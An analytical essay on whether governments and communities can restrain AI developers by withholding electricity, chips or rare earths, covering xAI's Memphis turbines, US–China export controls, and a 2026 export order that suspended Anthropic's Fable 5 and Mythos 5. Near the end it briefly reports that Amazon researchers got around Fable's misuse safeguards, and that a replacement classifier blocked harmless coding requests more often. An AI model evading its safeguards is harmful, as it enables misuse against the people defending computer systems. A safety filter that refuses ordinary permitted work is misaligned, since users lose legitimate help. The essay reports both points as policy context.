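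Electricity is also much easier to replace than an advanced chip. A megawatt from a gas turbine does the same work as one from a dam or a solar farm, and almost every country produces some electricity. Developers can also afford to pay far more than the normal price. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). One megawatt used all year is 8,760 megawatt-hours, so each megawatt-hour brings in at least $1,100. American factories pay somewhat under $100 per megawatt-hour. The revenue also has to cover the chips, but a developer with idle chips would gain by paying several times the usual price for power.

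By the same estimate, a one-gigawatt site that opens a year late loses $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue. This explains why developers build their own power stations when the grid is slow, even though the IEA warns that on-site power costs more and is harder to keep reliable.

### The Colossus turbines

The best-documented case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026. In 2024 it turned a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus 1. Fortune (2025) reported that the city's utility needed a new substation to deliver even the first 150 megawatts, and that xAI paid for it. In the meantime, xAI ran the site on portable gas turbines. It removed some of them in 2025, after protests, but Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* reports that the local chamber of commerce said they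 were removed because the substation had started delivering power.

For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, the company put its turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company in July 2025 that turbines on trailers needed no air permit if each stayed for less than 12 months. In a letter to Musk, Frank Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, cited court documents showing 18 turbines on the site by the end of August 2025, at least 27 by early January 2026 and 57 by May. Gaffney reports that state regulators counted 69 by July, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. That rivals the capacity of the largest power stations in Mississippi, and the company had assembled it in less than a year.

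The civil-rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that the turbines were an unpermitted power plant. It asked for pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The complaint covered at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. If a court counted one violation per turbine per day, the maximum fine would be about $3.4 million a day. At Cleanview's lowest figure, 495 megawatts of working data centre earns about $13.6 million a day, so a company comparing the two amounts would keep the turbines running.

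The federal government took the developer's side. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the suit threatened AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that xAI's model, Grok, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. Yet the Environmental Protection Agency had stated in January that it regulates even portable turbines as stationary sources, as Pallone pointed out. In October Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but not end it alone, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). At the end of that month she ruled that the turbines did not qualify for the mobile-source exemption. Penalties remain undecided.

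By then the company had largely secured its power supply. Mississippi had granted it a permit in March for a permanent plant of 41 turbines, and the state's permit board upheld the permit in November (Illan Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). The company, now called SpaceXSI, announced in *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026) that it had agreed with the state to remove all 69 portable turbines by July 2027. It said it was also paying to fit its portable turbines with pollution controls. The permanent plant will produce 1.2 gigawatts, about a third less than the turbines it replaces, so the company may need more power from elsewhere.

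The dispute therefore changed how the company generates its electricity, and perhaps how much it will have in 2027. It did not stop Colossus 2 from running, and nobody involved asked for anything about Grok's training or testing. The company has since become less dependent on turbine suppliers. According to Pallone, Musk spent about $1 billion in 2026 to buy the owner of one of the world's largest fleets of mobile turbines.

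Other developers are trying the same approach, though few have got as far. The IEA counts 70 gigawatts of proposed on-site power at data centres but only 5.6 gigawatts under construction, nearly all of it in the United States. Turbine orders for data centres rose 70 per cent in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, and this demand lengthens the wait for later buyers.

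### Building in the Gulf or in orbit

A developer can also build where electricity and permits are easier to get. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) reports that the planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi would use 5 gigawatts and cover ten square miles. Its power use would be nearly three times the capacity of the Southaven turbines. One government can approve the land, the power stations and the grid connection together, so the developer avoids years of separate negotiations. But it then depends on the Emirati state for all three, and on the US government for permission to export the chips.

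Some companies want to put data centres in orbits with almost constant sunlight, where solar panels could power chips without a grid connection or objections from neighbours. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google announced the same month that it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres.

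Scaling up from one chip in orbit to a gigawatt would take about three square kilometres of solar panels, since a square metre of panel that converts a quarter of the sunlight reaching it yields about 340 watts. The satellites would also need large radiators, because in a vacuum they can shed heat only by radiating it. Google's researchers estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram before the cost of launching such a system was comparable to the energy bill of a data centre on Earth, and thought this might happen by the mid-2030s. Orbital data centres are therefore unlikely to help a developer that is short of power this decade, unless AI itself greatly speeds up the engineering.

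A developer that moved its computers to orbit would still need government permission. An American company needs federal licences to launch satellites and to communicate with them. The developer would escape town councils and county health departments, but the federal government could veto every new batch of computers.

### What local refusals have achieved

American voters turned against data centres in 2026. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and the industry lost 40 of them (Williams, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, 2026). Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters were mainly concerned about utility bills and pollution.

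The measures differed greatly in force. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists bans, megawatt limits, zoning referendums on particular sites, voter-approval requirements and advisory questions. A zoning referendum can stop a specific project, while a ban in a town where nobody planned to build changes little. It is too early to know how many of the affected projects will move elsewhere, but older cases show more clearly what happens after a refusal.

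| Place | What happened | Effect on data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, 2019 | The government halted approvals, then reopened them under strict efficiency rules | Stopped new ones for a time, then changed their terms |
| Ireland, 2022 | The grid operator froze new projects unless they could generate their own power | Changed their terms |
| Cerrillos, Chile, 2024 | A court partly annulled approval for a Google site because of its effect on groundwater | Google withdrew its design and announced one with air cooling |
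| Memphis, 2024–25 | The utility could not supply full power until it had a new substation | xAI opened on turbines and paid for the substation |
| Southaven, 2025–26 | Residents and the NAACP challenged the turbines | A removal date, and a promise of pollution controls from the company |
| 40 US communities, November 2026 | Voters chose to restrict or reject data centres | Probably some cancellations and moves |

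Ireland has since made its terms permanent. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* reports that a new data centre there must provide enough generation or storage to match the maximum power it requests from the grid, and also develop additional renewable supply. These demanding conditions show that a grid operator can make large technology companies build things they would not otherwise have built. However, the conditions concern electricity, as those in Chile concerned water.

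### Delay or leverage?

Local vetoes fail to meet most of the conditions for leverage over a developer's conduct. A developer refused in one place can build in another, because the United States alone has nearly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, and a company needs only a handful of good sites. Local officials also cannot see what a data centre's computers are doing. An electricity meter measures how much power the computers use, but officials cannot tell from that whether they are training a dangerous model.

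The deeper problem is that local authorities' aims and legal powers have little to do with the dangers of AI. A county wants lower bills, less noise and more tax revenue, and the developer can pay to meet most of these demands, as the main objection to Hirschman would predict. Even a county worried about dangerous AI could not easily use its permits to address the danger. An air regulator has to decide whether a turbine meets pollution limits, so a court would probably strike down a permit that depended on safety tests of a chatbot.

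A year's delay would still be valuable to anyone who wants more time to prepare for advanced AI. If many communities refuse at once, builders will run short of places that have land, a gas pipeline and a strong grid connection. But a general shortage also slows a leading developer's rivals, and may hurt them more, because the leader already has connected sites and can better afford turbines. Newcomers lost out in west London, where grid capacity went to whoever applied first. Data centres helped use it up, and from 2022 some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

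State governments are a more serious threat to developers than towns, and Texas is the most important state. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's authority, and by April 2026 large users had asked to connect about 410 gigawatts to it. Many of those requests will not lead to construction, since builders often apply in several places for one project. Even so, a moratorium in Texas would close one of the main alternatives to the crowded Virginia market. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Hinojosa has not yet taken office, and developers could build in other states, but they could not replace Texas quickly.

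### Why national control would be different

A national government that controlled the whole grid could restrain a developer more effectively than a local one, because a developer refused in one province could not move to the next. It could also apply the same rule to operating and new data centres, and appoint inspectors able to check what the computers were doing.

China's treatment of Bitcoin miners, who also run warehouses full of power-hungry chips, shows how fast cutting off electricity can work. In mid-2021 Chinese authorities ordered miners to stop, and local officials told power companies to cut them off. China had hosted close to half of the world's Bitcoin mining, and within weeks the global network's computing power had roughly halved. It recovered by about the end of the year, as miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and some mining in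 China continued in secret.

The United States is not set up to do the same. Private utilities serve most of its electricity customers, and states regulate what those utilities charge and where they build. Cities and customer-owned cooperatives run thousands of smaller utilities. *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that when the Energy Department wanted a single national rule for connecting large users, FERC told regional operators to write their own policies instead. Both approaches aimed to connect data centres faster. The government would also have to control gas supplies and generators to restrain a developer that generates its own power, as xAI does in Southaven.

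Political will may be a bigger obstacle than the structure of the grid, since the federal government has so far used its authority to keep Colossus 2 running. If the government changed course, an American developer would find it harder to move abroad than Bitcoin miners did when they left China in 2021, because it needs export licences to send advanced chips to many of the places where it might find power. Moving more than a gigawatt of equipment and building a new site would also take many months, during which most of those chips would be idle.

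## What happened when states withheld critical inputs?

No government has yet cut off a leading AI developer's chips or electricity to change how it builds its models, so the closest evidence comes from disputes between states. Since 2022 the United States has refused to sell China its best AI chips and the tools for making them, and it has pressed the Netherlands to do the same. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and then of cheap chips that carmakers need. The results depended mainly on how soon the loss caused harm and whether the target could retaliate.

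### American chip controls on China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales to China of AI chips that exceeded set limits on calculating speed and on how fast chips exchange data. It would normally refuse these licences. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. The department also restricted equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, the department relied partly on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign goods made with US technology or software.

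Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just within the limits, and Washington has revised the controls repeatedly since.

| Date | What the US government did |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Restricted the A100 and H100. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800. Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory |
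| April 2025 | Restricted the H20 |
| July 2025 | Agreed to allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Agreed to allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue |

These revisions left long gaps. Chinese companies could buy H800s for much of 2023 and H20s for more than a year after that.

### How Chinese developers responded

The H800's slower links were a handicap in training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange results. The Chinese developer DeepSeek worked around this by writing code that moved data while the chips were still calculating, and by designing a model that uses only about a twentieth of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each word. DeepSeek trained that model, V3, on just 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024.

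Other companies got hold of restricted chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies could also rent such chips legally, because the controls mostly cover where a chip goes rather than who uses it over the internet. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance are investing heavily in computing capacity outside China.

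Some Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single out distillation among the ways Chinese developers draw on American AI, because it may contribute a lot and would be comparatively easy to curb.

The remaining option was Chinese chips, and Huawei is their main designer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Memory is the main constraint, as a breakdown of Huawei's estimated production for 2026 shows.

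| Memory used | Huawei chips |
| --- | --- |
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Old stocks of Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A third of these chips therefore need foreign memory that the United States was trying to keep out of China, and Epoch AI expects the old stocks to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

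Processors constrain Huawei less than memory does. Goujon and colleagues calculate that Chinese factories could make enough logic dies for at least 1.2 million Huawei chips in 2027, and perhaps more than 6 million. The memory control came two years after the first restrictions on chips and tools, but it now limits Huawei more than they do. Washington could therefore limit China's output of finished chips by restricting whichever part China was worst at making.

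### The gap in hardware

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what China can build under these limits. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its computing power largely from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs to work out how much power each building could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the three working buildings held about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range would be only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

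Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Electricity is not the obstacle. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare power to match the total computing capacity of the United States, even though Huawei's systems use about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work.

Horinger could be a misleading example if China has much larger sites elsewhere. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed it. But *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips. If the site had as many chips per megawatt as Horinger, its full gigawatt would equal nearly 480,000 H100s. However, Z.ai has switched on only part of the site, and the report describes its computers as several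 clusters of 10,000 chips. At Horinger, 10,000 chips use about 15 megawatts. Both accounts could be right if Z.ai has built a gigawatt of capacity but has filled only a small part of it so far.

### The gap in models

Chinese models have done much better than these figures would suggest. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder notes that an independent index showed it roughly steady.

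More recent results vary with the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in July on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The same month, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American evaluation of hacking ability, where top US models averaged 76.2 per cent. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the overall performance gap had shrunk to 3 per cent, from 15 per cent earlier in the year. It also quoted Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, on Chinese models' continuing weaknesses in harder reasoning and tool use. General rankings probably understate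 the American lead on the most demanding tasks.

The shortage of chips is easier to see in the size of models and the number of users they can serve. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions because they lacked computing power. Huawei gave up plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

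Chinese chips are nonetheless already in use. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 handles substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash, a DeepSeek model, with each user receiving about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. DeepSeek's software also supports Nvidia's chips. Running a finished model is easier than training one, but training on Chinese chips may also be feasible. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

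### What the chip controls achieved

The controls have kept China far behind in hardware for four years, but they have won few concessions. The United States never offered to lift them if Chinese developers met a safety standard or stopped working with the army, so the developers had nothing to agree to. Their best course was to make do with the hardware they could get and help build a Chinese supply chain.

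Goujon and colleagues find that China's five largest chip toolmakers have increased sales by about 36 per cent a year since mid-2024, while the Chinese sales of the five largest foreign toolmakers have shrunk by about 3 per cent a year. Foreign firms still have roughly three-quarters of the Chinese market. The controls gave Chinese factories a strong reason to buy local tools that they had previously avoided, but do not explain all of the growth, because China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022.

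Washington cannot easily regain its influence by selling again. After it agreed to allow H20 sales in 2025, Chinese regulators told companies not to buy the chip, partly to protect demand for Chinese ones. But a single American decision to relax the controls substantially could still undo much of the delay they caused. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, that is more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

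### Washington and the Dutch

Restricting American chipmaking tools would have achieved little if China could have bought tools from other countries. The Netherlands had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, but ASML still sold China its older immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and can print circuits down to the 7-nanometre generation. The United States wanted to stop those sales too. Dylan's finding that ASML gave the Dutch little leverage comes from the negotiations that followed.

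President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month. In June 2023 the Netherlands imposed licence requirements on ASML's most advanced immersion machines. In October the United States claimed authority over some less advanced models as well. The Dutch government adopted matching rules in September 2024, and the United States then stopped applying its own rules to those exports.

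The United States could claim this authority because ASML's machines depend on American technology. US regulators normally control a foreign product bound for China only if American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. In October 2023 they lowered that threshold to zero for these machines. The foreign direct product rule can cover even a product with no American parts, if it was made with American technology.

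ASML could not realistically remove its American links. Its subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, it has a large research site in Connecticut, and it builds EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Even the ordinary chips in its equipment come from American companies that use American design software.

The rule would have let the United States impose the controls even if the Netherlands had refused to cooperate, though doing so would have strained diplomatic relations somewhat. One former US official called the rule a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use.

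### Did ASML give the Dutch any leverage?

Dylan presents some evidence that it did. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, in October 2022, and a senior official publicly called this a "down payment" to show allies that America would share the cost. The controls also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV.

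ASML gained time as well. New licences in September 2023 let it keep shipping restricted machines until January 2024, and it reportedly sent 21 immersion machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29 per cent in 2023. Even the American claim of authority helped the Dutch, who could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them to act.

Dylan argues that most of this was not leverage. The United States would not have restricted its own toolmakers unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Netherlands revoked the late licences soon after Washington found out about them. Above all, none of the former US officials Dylan interviewed cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule. They mainly cited Biden's commitment to alliances and a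 worry that foreign companies would stop using American parts. Several regretted not moving faster.

Former officials have some reason to play down how much a small ally influenced them, and they may not have considered Dutch retaliation because the Dutch never threatened it. But their account fits Dutch incentives, because the Netherlands could have hurt American technology companies only by withholding EUV machines. That would have damaged ASML, its most valuable company, and given the United States a reason to cut off ASML's supply of parts.

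Chinese factories used the months between the first American controls and the last Dutch ones to stock up on machines that they can run for years. In August 2026 the US Congress was debating the MATCH Act, which would push the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing and supplying spare parts for restricted machines in Chinese factories. Goujon and colleagues expect that the machines would then degrade and eventually fail, but they warn that China could retaliate by restricting the minerals and magnets that the machines' makers need.

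### China's rare-earth controls

China showed in 2025 how effective it could be to retaliate by restricting critical inputs. Many electric motors need magnets that contain small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths that help the magnets work at high temperatures. China refines nearly all of both. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. The requirement applied to exports to every country, and officials approved applications slowly.

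China's magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, about a quarter of the amount a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week, Suzuki paused production of one car model in Japan, and several European parts makers shut down production lines. The sales China gave up were small by comparison, since it exports only a few billion dollars' worth of magnets a year.

The United States retaliated in late May by restricting exports of chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine technology to China. In a deal made in London in June, China agreed to speed up licences, and by early July the United States had lifted the new restrictions. Much of China's gain was therefore relief from penalties that the United States had only just imposed. But the United States also agreed in July to allow H20 sales again, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked that decision to the magnet deal.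 By August, magnet exports had recovered to more than 6,000 tonnes.

A second round began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Anyone in the world would need a Chinese licence to export a magnet or related product if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up at least 0.1 per cent of it. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China could enforce this worldwide, but they think the threat of using it against chosen targets might be enough.

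Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and halved a 20 per cent tariff linked to the fentanyl trade. China suspended the October rules for a year and agreed to buy American soybeans, but kept the licence requirements it had imposed in April. Goujon and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Beijing was still prepared to use rare earths against new American technology controls.

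Trump had other reasons to want a truce, since the tariffs were also hurting American businesses, so it is hard to tell how much of China's success came from withholding rare earths. Still, the United States had been tightening its technology controls for three years, then suspended an important one after China withheld rare earths.

### How fast buyers found substitutes

Magnet supplies recovered in 2025 because China issued licences, not because buyers found another source. Lynas, an Australian company, produced its first dysprosium in Malaysia that May, but in small quantities. In July the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. Goujon and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight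 years on average to develop.

Japan's experience suggests that even a determined buyer remains dependent on its supplier for a long time. China cut off rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, stockpiled rare earths and redesigned products to use less of them. More than a decade later, it still bought around 60 per cent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 per cent.

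When an export ban targets a single country, buyers there can sometimes evade it faster than they can find substitutes. China banned exports of antimony, a metal used in batteries and ammunition, to the United States in December 2024. In the next five months, American buyers imported more antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico than in almost all of the previous three years, and much of it probably came from China. The April licence requirement was harder to evade because it covered every destination.

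### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes transistors and diodes that often cost a few cents each. A modern car can contain hundreds of them. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Europe but sends about 70 per cent of its output to China for packaging. Wingtech had been on the US blacklist since December 2024, so the ownership rule of September 2025 would have covered Nexperia too.

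On 30 September the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, saying its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court then suspended the chief executive and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory.

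By 28 October Honda had stopped production at its factory in Mexico and was cutting output in the United States and Canada. Other companies make similar parts, but carmakers usually have to test a replacement for months before they can trust it in a brake or an airbag. China began allowing exports again in early November, after the Busan meeting, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November.

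China's victory was partial because the court's measures against the chief executive and the owner stayed in place. Supply also remained disrupted. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory in late October, in a dispute over payment, and the two halves of the company kept operating separately. But the Netherlands had given up its emergency powers after only seven weeks. The Chinese factory was much easier to replace than ASML, yet it gave China more leverage over the Dutch than ASML had given the Dutch over Washington.

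### Why speed mattered more than importance

Withholding AI chips put less immediate pressure on the target than withholding magnets or diodes, even though chips are far more valuable. The pressure depended on how soon the shortage caused harm compared with how long a replacement would take.

| Input withheld | Time until serious harm | Time to replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips for China | Years, as the gap in computing power grew | Huawei's chips stay three to four years behind until at least 2030 |
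| HBM for China | One to two years, as stocks ran down | Probably the 2030s for supply on Nvidia's scale |
| Rare-earth magnets for carmakers | Five to eight weeks | Several years |
| Nexperia's parts for carmakers | Less than four weeks | Months |

A car factory stops without magnets, but a Chinese AI developer that can't get new Nvidia chips keeps using its old ones. A leading AI developer that lost access to new chips would be in a similar position. Losing a cloud contract or electricity would be closer to a carmaker running out of magnets.

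China put pressure on the American and Dutch governments by hurting carmakers, which had done nothing to provoke it but which those governments wanted to protect. Someone who cut off a leading AI developer's supplies might also hurt bystanders, though by accident, and the hospitals and banks that rely on the developer's models would soon demand that the supplies be restored.

### When the target is a company

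The United States has also used these powers against individual companies. In April 2018 it banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken the terms of an earlier sanctions settlement. ZTE relied on American chips and software, and about three weeks later it announced it had stopped its main operations. To have the ban lifted, it paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted ten years of oversight by compliance monitors chosen by the US government.

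No state in the other cases accepted anything so intrusive. ZTE had no minerals to withhold in return, and it could not spend a decade building a new supply chain while its customers left. Complying also hurt it much less than closing down would have. An AI developer told to let outsiders test its models would face a choice similar to ZTE's, whereas China, to comply, would have had to give up its hopes of leading in a technology it considers vital.

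ZTE also shows how a government can rescue a company. Trump offered to help it get back into business after Xi appealed to him, and its survival became part of wider trade talks. Huawei had even stronger support at home. In 2020 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and its revenue fell by 29 per cent the following year, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands. Huawei survived on stockpiled chips, other businesses and help from the Chinese state. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

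The US government could therefore easily restrain a leading American AI developer, but restraining a developer that the government supported would be much harder. A developer would have few ways to evade its own government. Smugglers can move a few thousand chips through shell companies, but they could not secretly equip a site the size of Colossus 2.

A chip cutoff may also hurt the leading developer more than it hurt Chinese developers, who could distil American models and copy published methods. The leader would have nobody ahead of it to copy. But it would start with far more chips than DeepSeek ever had, and with better AI to help it use them efficiently.

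A government may be able to restrict a leading AI developer in its own country without touching the developer's chips. In 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to shut off its Claude Fable 5 model for all users within days of its launch, according to Goujon and colleagues.

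## Do governments need physical chokepoints, or is law enough?

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's two best models off the market by sending the company a letter, without withholding chips or electricity. The letter worked because Anthropic is an American company, sells a public product and chose to obey. A developer that hid its work, or one that the government wanted to protect, would be much harder to restrain by law alone.

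### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company not to let any foreign national use either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

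Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that day. Its older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the same flaws. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's response to the problem. Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, so in principle it could have threatened to cut the company off. Instead, a US company, presumably Amazon, took the concern to senior officials, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends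 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the department's export-control bureau later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to.

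### What Anthropic conceded

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. His letter mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

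Anthropic said that, as part of its side of the arrangement, it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to share information about misuse quickly and to set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.

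These concessions were real but required fairly little of Anthropic, which had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and wanted common standards for the industry. It accepted no limit on the size of its training runs or on how it used its models internally. The shutdown, by contrast, cut customers off from its best models just as the company was preparing to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, argues that hostility from the administration, and the risk of another shutdown, could have obstructed the share sale.

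The government got something similar from OpenAI without a formal order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and the company began with a small group whose names it had shared with officials.

Anthropic's chips kept running throughout the dispute, so the company could still serve its older models or train new ones. Its foreign employees, though, could not work with the two restricted models. The order therefore shows that a government can stop a developer from selling a model, which is easier than stopping it from building one.

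### The supply-chain-risk designation

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had tried and failed to change Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared its products a supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered their removal within 180 days.

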